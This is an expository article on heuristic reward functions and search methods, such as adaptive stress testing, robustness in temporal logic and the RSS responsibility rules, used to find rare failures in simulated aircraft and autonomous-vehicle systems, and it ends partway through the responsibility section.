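# Heuristic Reward Functions for Finding Failures in Learned Systems

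## Failure search as a reward problem

A heuristic reward function is a numerical score, written by domain specialists, that guides a search for conditions under which an automated system fails. A computer simulates many situations, scores each one, and generates more like those that scored well. Much of the early work concerned aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars, where serious failures must be found before public use but are too rare for ordinary testing to find.

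Failures are hard to find mainly because they are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that self-driving cars are hard to make safe because dangerous events are rare and, at the same time, a driving scene has a very large number of variables. Medical diagnosis, aerospace and language models have the same problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may answer safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information in response to one of the billions of requests it receives after release.

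### A car at a crosswalk

A simple test case from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A car drives at 25 miles per hour toward a crosswalk on an otherwise empty neighbourhood road. A pedestrian starts 2 or 4 metres short of the centre of the car's lane and walks across. The car's sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with some noise, a filter smooths the measurements, and a driving program decides how hard to brake.

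The driving program is the system under test, whose failures the engineers want to find, and it stays fixed throughout the search. The road, the pedestrian and the sensors form its environment, and a simulator advances the program and environment together in small time steps. The program here is a standard car-following formula, adapted to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsafe, but the flaw suited their aim of testing whether a search could expose bad driving.

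A disturbance is anything the search can vary to make the system fail. Here it consists of six numbers at each time step: the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors in the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. Koren and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, so in the most likely case the pedestrian holds a steady course and the sensors read correctly. In other applications, experts write this model by hand or fit it to recorded data. The disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulator, so replaying a sequence of them reproduces the run exactly.

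The failure test is a yes-or-no rule applied to the run, such as whether the car hit the pedestrian. For aircraft, the usual rule is whether two planes had a near mid-air collision, meaning they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

The search agent, the program that picks the disturbances, only needs the simulator to reset, advance one step under a chosen disturbance, and report how probable that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The agent can treat the system under test as a black box, so it can test software whose code is unavailable. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested aircraft collision avoidance software that they received as a compiled binary with its internal state hidden.

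### Three different tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three separate meanings of "finding failures". Here, $X$ is a whole sequence of disturbances, $p(X)$ is its probability under the model, and $F$ is the set of sequences that end in failure.

- Falsification: find any $X$ in $F$.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: find the $X$ in $F$ for which $p(X)$ is largest.
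- Failure probability estimation: find $P_{\text{fail}}$, the total probability of all the sequences in $F$.

Falsification is the least demanding, since one counterexample is enough to prove that a system can fail. But that counterexample may be of little use because, as Lee and colleagues observe, some failure is almost always reachable in many domains. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving program to avoid a crash. Searching for the most likely failure ranks such freak events lower. It also gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely as the one found. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) counts this bound among the method's benefits. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and the method can settle on a local optimum instead. It also applies to each failure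 separately, so a system with many different failures, each a little less likely than the one found, could still fail often.

Only the third task yields a failure rate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) attempted it for highway driving in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They fitted a model of ordinary traffic to public recordings and estimated how often the time to collision would fall below a danger threshold. Their method, importance sampling, draws situations from an altered distribution in which danger is common, then weights each dangerous run by how much less probable it would be in ordinary traffic. It produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain random sampling. The weights are essential to the estimate. If a search agent crashes the car in half of its runs, that fraction does not measure how often the car crashes on the road.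 An overview from the Stanford AI Lab accordingly assigns reinforcement learning to the first two tasks and importance sampling to the third.

### What one in a million means for random testing

Suppose the driving program hits the pedestrian in one run out of a million when the simulator draws disturbances at random from the probability model. The chance that $N$ runs contain no collision is $(1-10^{-6})^N$, or about $e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}$. This chance is 99% for ten thousand runs and still 37% for a million. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

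Measuring the failure rate takes far more runs than finding one failure. O'Kelly and colleagues give the rule that an estimate with relative error $\epsilon$ needs on the order of $1/(P_{\text{fail}}\,\epsilon^2)$ runs. For a rate of one in a million and an error of 10%, that is 100 million runs. At one second of computing per run, they would take a little over three years on a single processor, and engineers would have to repeat them whenever they changed the driving program. This is feasible for a toy crosswalk, where each run takes far less than a second, but much harder with a simulator that renders camera images and runs a complete driving system on them.

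A failure rate of one in a million is still too high to ignore, because a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day at crosswalks would hit an average of one a day.

Enumerating the possibilities is worse than sampling them. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) considers a shortcut, which is to assume that pedestrians walk in straight lines and vary only their speed. This makes the problem small but misses the pedestrian who turns halfway across or walks into a sensor's blind spot. Without the shortcut, a run of 50 steps with six numbers per step has 300 free variables. Allowing each just two values gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

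### Search as a sequence of decisions

The solution is to let earlier runs guide later ones. This can be framed as a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal is to find one that maximizes the expected total reward. In failure search, the search agent's actions are the disturbances, and the car is part of the agent's environment. If the simulator's state is hidden, the agent can use the list of disturbances so far instead, because the same list always leads to the same state.

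Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that find a good policy by trial and error. In the version Koren and colleagues applied to the crosswalk, a neural network takes in the relative position and velocity of car and pedestrian and outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm compares the reward that followed each disturbance with the reward it had predicted. It then adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to more reward than predicted more probable, keeping each adjustment small so that training stays stable. The network learns only from differences in reward, so it learns nothing from a batch in which every run receives the same reward.

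Monte Carlo tree search keeps an explicit record of what it has tried, in the form of a branching tree whose root is the start of the run. Each round has four steps. The algorithm follows promising branches down from the root, adds a new disturbance where the recorded branches end, plays the rest of the run out with randomly drawn disturbances, and uses the resulting reward to update its estimates for every branch it passed through. To decide which branch is promising it picks the disturbance $x$ that maximises

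$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward that has followed $x$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s,x)$ count the visits to the state and to that disturbance, and the constant $c$ sets the taste for novelty. The second term is large for a branch with few visits, so the search keeps returning to neglected options. Disturbances usually come from a continuous range, so a further rule limits how fast new branches appear; otherwise the algorithm would never visit any branch twice.

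Neither method is always better. In one crosswalk scenario, where the pedestrian started 2 metres from the lane centre, tree search needed about 4.9 million simulator steps on average to find a collision, while reinforcement learning converged after 800,000. When the pedestrian started at 4 metres, where their average behaviour already leads to a collision, tree search needed about 18,500. Reinforcement learning found the more likely collision in both cases.

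### The objective and reward of adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) applies these search methods to the second task. A group around Ritchie Lee introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, and recent work such as *ROBOGATE* (2026), on testing robot policies, still describes it in the same terms: a Markov decision process, solved by reinforcement learning, for the most likely path to failure. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, with $x_t$ the disturbance and $s_t$ the simulator state at step $t$, $T$ the last step and $E$ the set of failure states, the objective is

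$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Assuming that disturbances at different steps are independent, the product is the probability of the whole path. For continuous quantities it is a probability density, which can rank paths but does not give the probability of a crash. For example, Lee and colleagues report a near mid-air collision with a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is meaningful only in comparison with the densities of other paths.

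Reinforcement learning cannot work directly with a constraint such as "must end in failure". It maximises a sum of rewards. AST therefore recasts the objective as a reward with three parts:

$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -C & \text{if the run ends without failure}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

The reward $R_E$ for a failure is zero or more, and the crosswalk experiments use zero. $C$ is a large penalty, which users can replace with a measure of how far the run was from failing, if they have one. The third part penalizes less probable disturbances more heavily, subtracting about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 6.9 for one in a thousand. It uses logarithms because rewards are added over a run, and the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. Among runs that end in failure,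 the most probable path therefore has the highest total reward.

$C$ must be larger than any difference in log-likelihood between paths, so that even a very unlikely collision scores higher than a safe crossing. Koren and colleagues set the penalty for a run without a collision at 10,000 or more, and replaced the log-likelihood with a closely related penalty based on how far each disturbance is from the average disturbance. The collisions they found had total rewards between −1.7 and −161, far above the reward for any run without a collision.

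### Where the reward points the wrong way

So the reward has its maximum in the right place, but that maximum is hard to reach. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a mature system fails only under a series of unlikely disturbances, and the likelihood term penalizes each of them.

Suppose a search has not yet found a collision, and each run that ends without one incurs a penalty of 100,000. In the first run, the pedestrian holds a steady course, the sensors read correctly and the car stops. The likelihood penalty is zero, so the total reward is −100,000. In the second run, the pedestrian veers toward the car for 20 steps, with a likelihood penalty of 2 per step, and the car narrowly misses. The total is −100,040, which makes the near miss the worse run. Both runs incur the large penalty, so the agent can learn only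 from the likelihood penalty, which favours the first run. An agent that learns well from such data will make the pedestrian walk normally and the sensors read correctly, and the better it learns this, the less likely it is to find a collision.

Researchers call this a sparse-reward or hard-exploration problem. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must complete several sub-tasks in the right order before scoring any points. AST without a heuristic is arguably harder in one respect, because its reward between failures is misleading as well as uninformative.

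Longer runs make failures even harder to find by chance. If a collision requires ten unusual disturbances in a row, each with a one-in-four chance of arising at random, the whole sequence has a chance of about one in a million. If the simulator halves its time steps and the same push must persist for twenty independent draws, the chance of the same collision on the same road falls to about one in a trillion.

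Koren and Kochenderfer tested three search methods on three versions of the crosswalk, giving each method 100 iterations. In the easy version, the average disturbance already led to a collision, and the final penalty was smaller the closer the pedestrian ended to the car. Every method found collisions quickly, and reinforcement learning found the most likely ones. In the medium version, the pedestrian started farther back and the penalty no longer depended on distance. Reinforcement learning found no collisions, while tree search still did. The hard version kept the medium version's starting position but halved the time step and doubled the number of steps. Tree search also failed in this version, and only go-explore, a method built for hard exploration, found a collision.

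The step from medium to hard isolates the effect of run length fairly well. The step from easy to medium changed both the starting position and the distance term, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the failure. The result still fits the mechanism, because reinforcement learning, which depends most heavily on differences in reward, was the first method to fail when those differences no longer guided the search toward collisions.

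AST's better-known successes had this kind of help. When Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random sampling equal computing time on 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, random sampling found no near mid-air collisions at any budget they tried, while tree search found more as its budget grew. This is good evidence that guided search beats random testing. But because the reward included the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach, the comparison does not show that the reward for failure and the likelihood term could have been enough on their own. Even with the distance term, a longer search found a near mid-air collision in only 18 of 100 encounters. For the other 82, it was unclear whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

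Anyone who knows traffic can see that a run in which the car narrowly misses a pedestrian is a better lead than one in which the car waits for the pedestrian to cross. The failure test classifies both runs as non-failures, and the likelihood term may score the near miss lower. What can specialists add to the reward to distinguish promising runs from hopeless ones before the search finds its first failure?

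## Measuring how close a run came to failure

Specialists can add a score for the runs that did not fail. In the crosswalk example, the score could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. A run with a gap of half a metre would rank as closer to failure than one with a gap of ten metres.

### What a heuristic reward is

A heuristic reward is a function $h$ that assigns a number to every run and is used to rank the runs that have not failed. If runs $X$ and $Y$ both end safely and $h(X) > h(Y)$, a search that keeps varying $X$ should reach a failure sooner than one that keeps varying $Y$. The specialist who writes $h$ is guessing at this ranking, and the guess is usually well informed but can be wrong.

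Corso and colleagues use the opposite sign, so the cost falls as a run becomes less safe. They also ask that the cost be below some threshold exactly when the run has failed. A score with this property can also serve as the failure test. Some widely used scores lack it, so a search that uses them needs a separate test.

The failure test has only two values, so it cannot rank safe runs, while the likelihood term ranks them by how ordinary their disturbances were. Corso and colleagues combine likelihood with a heuristic reward in two ways. The first scores safe runs by the heuristic alone and failures by likelihood alone, so that likelihood cannot divert the search before it finds a first failure. The second includes a multiple of the likelihood in every run's score. This may be easier to optimise, but the user has to choose the multiple.

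A novelty bonus depends on what the search has already tried, so replaying a run shrinks its novelty bonus but leaves its heuristic reward unchanged. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, used a term of this type to stop a search from repeating one failure. Once the search had sampled every step of a path often enough, their program found the step where the best action was furthest ahead of the second best, and lowered the reward there by a fixed amount. This made the search more likely to try other paths, even though the original path was still as close to failure as before. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a tool, FalsifyAI, that uses both signals. An inner loop makes small changes to an input to bring it closer to failure, and an outer loop keeps inputs that produce new behaviour.

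### Miss distance in aircraft encounters

The simplest heuristic reward is miss distance, a measure of how close a safe run came to failing. In the best-known example, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a conflict and tells them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS.

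Each search began from one encounter between two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The search agent then controlled each aircraft's acceleration, turns and climb rate. The simulated pilots obeyed the software's first instruction after five seconds and any later one after three. During that time the search agent kept control of speed and turns. The sensors had no noise. Tree search had 2,000 rounds per encounter, with at most 50 one-second steps.

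A run counted as a failure if the aircraft had a near mid-air collision, meaning they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. For every other run, Lee and colleagues replaced the constant penalty $C$ with the miss distance $d$, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest approach, so the run earned $-d$ at its end.

In several of the 18 near mid-air collisions the search found in 100 encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. The pilot then began the climb from below the other aircraft, back toward it. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre hard against the instruction before obeying it, which Lee and colleagues considered very rare in practice.

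Another test used three aircraft that started on a circle and flew toward its centre. With 1,000 rounds per encounter, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, the software told all three aircraft to hold the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem. The software coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two. The search found this real design problem without guidance on where to look, which is a good sign for the method.

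A differential version of the search looked for situations that the new system handles worse than the old one. It ran two simulators side by side, one with each system, starting from the same encounter and using the same random seeds. The total reward was

$$r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} + \text{log-likelihoods of both runs},$$

where $r$ is $R_E$ for a near mid-air collision and $-d$ otherwise. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X, and they came from 10 encounters. When the two systems swapped roles, the search found 39 collisions under TCAS, from 22 encounters.

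Large random simulations also favoured ACAS X, which lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. The differential result agrees in direction, but its counts are small. Paths from the same encounter are not independent, so it is safer to count encounters, 10 against 22, than paths. Neither count is a failure rate, because the search seeks out failures. The reward can also mislead the search, because it scores moving the old system's aircraft 1,000 feet further apart the same as bringing the new system's aircraft 1,000 feet closer together.

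### Trading distance against likelihood

AST adds miss distance to log-likelihood, so the unit of distance affects how much each term contributes to the reward. One of the collisions that Lee and colleagues found had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, whose natural logarithm is about −40. With distances in feet, that log-likelihood would affect the reward only as much as 40 feet of separation. With distances in nautical miles, coming 3,000 feet closer would raise the reward by only about 0.5, and the likelihood term would dominate. Changing the unit can therefore change which of two runs gets the higher total reward, even though their order by miss distance stays the same.

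Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, dealt with this explicitly. Their system under test was commercial software, still in development, that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. The search agent chose the waypoints and the wind. A run failed if the software reported a length for some turn that differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. If $\delta$ is the largest such discrepancy in a run, in feet, the miss distance was

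$$d = 100 \log \frac{10}{\delta}.$$

A discrepancy of 1 foot gives a miss distance of 230, one of 5 feet gives 69, and one of 10 feet gives zero. Failures have negative values. Moss and colleagues chose the factor of 100 to put miss distance in the same range as the log-likelihood.

In 5,000 runs, the search by Moss and colleagues produced 4,394 failures, while random sampling produced 5. Sampling routes from an existing navigation database, which was closer to the developers' usual practice, produced none. For about the first 500 runs, however, the search behaved much like random sampling, and its safe runs had a similar spread of miss distances. Moss and colleagues concluded that miss distance was a noisy measure of the true distance to a failure. The first failure came at run 61 for the search and run 128 for random sampling, a gap that luck could explain. Most of the 4,394 failures came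 later, as the search exploited the ones it had found, and some differed only slightly from one another. The experiment therefore shows that the search was good at repeating and refining failures, but it is weaker evidence that miss distance led to them.

Their formula also shows how easily a combined reward can go wrong. A safe run earned $\log p - d$, and a failure earned 100 times that amount, which favours failures only if the amount is positive. If two runs each have a log-likelihood of −60, one with a discrepancy of 9 feet, which is not a failure, earns about −70, while one with a discrepancy of 11 feet, which is a failure, earns about −5,000. The failures in this experiment were mostly far more severe, so the problem may never have arisen.

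### Turning a written requirement into a number

Distance is an obvious measure when the failure is a collision. Other requirements involve several quantities, time limits and conditions, and without a general method a specialist would have to invent a new score for each. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides such a method. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, such as "speed is at most 120". Users combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and with words about time such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can have a time limit.

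Every formula in this language has a robustness, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. The rules are short:

- For a comparison such as "$x$ is at most $c$", robustness is the margin $c - x$.
- For "not", reverse the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values. For "or", take the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest value over the time interval. For "eventually", take the largest.

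Robustness is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it failed. It therefore has the threshold property that Corso and colleagues ask for, with the threshold at zero. A search for a failure can then minimize robustness.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle and brake at a few points over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the time limit, for a robustness of +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a robustness of −0.21. The failure test gives the first run the same result as a run in which the car never moves, but robustness shows that the first run would have failed if the car had gone slightly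 faster.

The aircraft requirement takes one more step. Let $d_h$ and $d_v$ be the horizontal and vertical separation in feet. The requirement is that, at all times, it is not the case that both $d_h < 500$ and $d_v < 100$. The margins of the two comparisons are $500 - d_h$ and $100 - d_v$, and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" reverses the sign, which turns the smaller margin into the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$. "Always" then takes the minimum over time:

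$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

### Two near misses, three rankings

Runs A and B are both safe. Run A passes through the three positions listed below. In run B, the aircraft come closest at 700 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, and are further apart in both directions at every other moment.

| Moment | $d_h$ | $d_v$ | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger value |
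|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, start | 2,000 | 50 | 1,500 | −50 | 1,500 |
| Run A, middle | 900 | 150 | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| Run A, end | 600 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Run B, closest | 700 | 90 | 200 | −10 | 200 |

Runs A and B have the same smallest value, 200, so they tie on robustness. Run A is closer to failure by straight-line distance, because its aircraft come within 671 feet of each other, compared with 706 feet in run B.

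A third option is to divide each margin by its limit before comparing, so that a vertical shortfall of 100 feet counts as much as a horizontal one of 500 feet. Run A's three values become 3, 0.8 and 2, for a minimum of 0.8. Run B's minimum is 0.4, so it is now clearly closer to failure. Run A's score now comes from the middle of the run instead of the end.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Closer to failure |
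|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in feet | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| Straight-line distance in feet | 671 | 706 | A |
| Robustness scaled by each limit | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |

Run B is probably closer to failure, given how aircraft move. Its vertical separation is already below the limit, so the search only has to shift the horizontal path by 200 feet, which a jet covers in well under a second. Closing a vertical gap of 200 feet takes 8 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, the usual climb rate in ACAS X advisories. But this depends on what the search agent controls, because an agent that could change only altitude could not turn run B into a failure.

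The problem with straight-line distance is worse, because no threshold on it can separate safe runs from failures. Two aircraft separated by 450 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically have had a near mid-air collision, but an aircraft that passes directly over another with 110 feet to spare has not. The straight-line distance is 459 feet for the failure and only 110 feet for the safe pass. Robustness is −10 for the failure and +10 for the safe pass, so its sign classifies both correctly.

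Lee and colleagues defend the distance at closest approach because it falls steadily as the aircraft converge and reaches its minimum at a near mid-air collision. This is a fair description of two aircraft closing along a fixed line, but it does not hold across different geometries. Their search could still detect failures because it tested for them separately and rewarded them with $R_E$ instead of $-d$. But the distance probably guided the search towards failures less well, because among safe runs the reward favoured passes directly overhead over passes at the same altitude just outside the horizontal limit.

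### When one quantity hides another

Robustness tied runs A and B because it counts a vertical foot the same as a horizontal foot. When a requirement mixes units, one quantity can completely hide another. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, robustness is the larger of $4000 - \text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed} - 20$. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 30, these values are 1,000 and 10, so robustness is 1,000. Slowing the car to 21 leaves robustness at 1,000, even though a failure requires a slow car as well as a fast engine. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise the limit to 240,000 and make the problem worse.

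Robustness is also not smooth, because it depends on one quantity at one moment and can switch abruptly to another. At the end of run A, reducing the horizontal separation from 600 to 510 feet does not change the score, because the vertical margin of 200 feet is larger than the horizontal margin. If the vertical margin then falls, the score falls with it until the horizontal margin is the larger of the two. A search therefore gets no reward for a useful change to a quantity that is not currently setting the score.

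**Normalising.** Dividing each quantity by its typical range puts them all on a common scale. This takes little effort and is often enough, but Corso and colleagues point out that the ranges may not be known in advance. Dividing by the limits, as in the aircraft example, avoids this problem but assumes that the limits reflect how hard each margin is to close. It is also impossible when a limit is zero, as when an aircraft's altitude must stay above zero.

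**Smoothing.** A smooth function can stand in for the maximum. A common choice is

$$\frac{1}{k}\log\left(e^{ka} + e^{kb}\right),$$

which is close to the larger of $a$ and $b$ when $k$ is large. Both quantities now affect the score, and the score has a slope that optimisers can follow. But it no longer agrees exactly with the failure test. The failure at 450 and 90 feet has two scaled margins of −0.1. With $k=1$ the smooth score is +0.59, which would mark a real failure as safe. With $k=10$ it is −0.03, which has the right sign, but the function is now nearly as sharp as the original maximum. Smoothing also does little for the scale problem, since a value of 1,000 still swamps a value of 10. Its main benefit is for methods that follow gradients, and a search that treats the system under test as a black box cannot compute a gradient through it.

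**Choosing one part at a time.** Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the quantities at all. Their method borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. In each round, the program picks one part of the requirement and tries to reduce its margin. It counts only the moments at which the run already violates the other part, so that success on the chosen part is a failure of the whole requirement. To decide which part to pick, it compares the progress on each:

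$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{largest margin so far} - \text{latest margin}}{\text{largest margin so far}}.$$

The gain is the fraction by which a margin shrinks, so the units cancel. Cutting an engine-speed margin from 1,000 to 700 is a gain of 0.3, and cutting a speed margin from 10 to 4 is a gain of 0.6. An extra term favours parts that the program has tried less often. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied one signal by factors from one hundredth to one thousand, the method's performance hardly changed. The method also did better than Breach, an established tool, on ordinary benchmarks.

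This method needs runs that already violate one part. For the two near misses, it could use the horizontal margin and count only moments with less than 100 feet of vertical separation. Run A would then score 1,500 and run B 200, which is a sensible ranking. If it used the vertical margin instead, it would count only moments with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. Neither run has any, so neither would receive a useful score. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that violating each part separately is fairly easy, even if violating both at once is hard.

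### How these scores compare with random search

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition provides evidence on how much these scores help. Its organisers publish simulated systems with requirements in temporal logic. Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The results include uniform random sampling, which uses no score.

Random sampling finds failures surprisingly often. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested it on 21 requirements, with ten attempts at each. It found a failure in every attempt on 12 requirements, taking 4 to 251 simulations on average, depending on the requirement. It succeeded in some attempts on 3 and in none on 6. Failures are therefore not rare on more than half of the benchmark, where a heuristic reward can at most save some simulations, and sometimes it saves none. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini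 and colleagues (2026) report that random sampling violated a limit on engine speed after 7.6 simulations on average, while all five tools that tried the same requirement with freely shaped inputs needed more.

The results on the 6 requirements where random sampling failed are more informative. Ψ-TaLiRo, which fits a statistical model to previous robustness values and uses it to pick the next input, also failed in every attempt on 5 of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Ψ-TaLiRo spread one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a system. FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, succeeded in every attempt on all 6. It also seeks low robustness, but it first builds a simplified model of the system and uses that to compute the most promising input. Success evidently depends on more than the quality of the score.

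Three requirements in the 2026 results test the scale problem, because they mix engine speed with road speed. Each has the form "if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below a certain speed for its first few seconds". Two of the tools below, Ψ-TaLiRo and ARIsTEO, use ordinary robustness. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the system and uses the real simulator to check what it finds. ForeSee, a successor to the bandit approach, measures margins for selected parts of a requirement and uses yes-or-no answers for the rest. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent, rewarding it at every time step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. For inputs in a fixed format, the table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts.

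| Speed limit in the requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | Ψ-TaLiRo | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 for 4 seconds | 10; 157 | 10; 270 | 10; 305 | 10; 108 | 10; 34 |
| 50 for 8 seconds | 10; 472 | 4; 982 | 6; 782 | 10; 252 | 10; 53 |
| 65 for 20 seconds | 10; 327 | 6; 569 | 9; 472 | 10; 149 | 10; 35 |

Both tools that use ordinary robustness did worse than random sampling on all three requirements, while ForeSee did better, as one would expect if engine speed were hiding road speed. But the tools also differ in other ways. On the plain speed limit of 120, where no second quantity can hide the road speed, ForeSee succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and random sampling in none, so some of ForeSee's advantage must come from elsewhere. CRLFal's results are good evidence for rewarding every step instead of only the end of a run, although the CRLFal team, like the others, chose its own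 settings. Khandait and colleagues declined to name an overall winner.

Engineers can also write the score by hand. The tool ATheNA averages robustness with a function that its developers wrote for each requirement after studying the simulated system. For a pacemaker model, this function favoured low settings of the target heart rate. ATheNA found a failure in all ten attempts, after about 130 simulations on average, while random sampling found one in eight of ten attempts, after about 572. For a requirement that the car stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, the developers gave robustness no weight and relied on their own idea of how throttle and brake should vary. With freely shaped inputs, ATheNA found no failures in ten attempts, while random sampling found failures in three.

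Some searches in 2026 hardly needed a score. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs. Its prompt contained the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent runs, including the moment that determined each robustness value. The model ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, even though it had only 100 simulations per attempt. On 6 of them, its first input caused a failure in every attempt, before it had received any robustness value, apparently by using facts such as that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. On a controller that positions a magnet, where the names were less informative, the model succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after an average of 39 simulations.

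## Deciding which failures are worth finding

A search can find failures quickly and still be of little use to engineers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a crosswalk test in which AST returned the 25 failures requested, all of them alike. In each, the lead car stopped well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked up to the car until the two were too close. No driving program could have prevented this, and the other 24 runs added almost nothing to the first.

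Both problems come from the reward. The search agent controls the pedestrian, and a collision earns the same reward whether the car hits the pedestrian or the pedestrian walks into the car. Small changes to a likely failure usually produce another likely failure, so a search that favours likely failures tends to stay with the first kind of failure it finds. A more accurate miss distance would only help the search find the same 25 runs sooner.

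Specialists usually know which failures they could act on, and they can encode at least four kinds of relevance:

- Responsibility: whether the system under test should have prevented the failure.
- Plausibility: whether the conditions that caused it could arise in real use.
- Severity: how much harm it would do.
- Variety: whether it differs from the failures the search has already found.

AST's likelihood term covers part of plausibility. The rest needs extra terms in the reward or a stricter failure test.

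### Rules for assigning responsibility

A program needs a precise definition of fault to compute responsibility. Corso, Du and colleagues took theirs from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can rule out every accident. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

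The rules formalise five pieces of common sense. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that nobody has given them. They should be careful where visibility is poor, and must avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a formula for the minimum safe gap. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, speeds up during that time, and then brakes only as hard as the rules require. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the safe gap is

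$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

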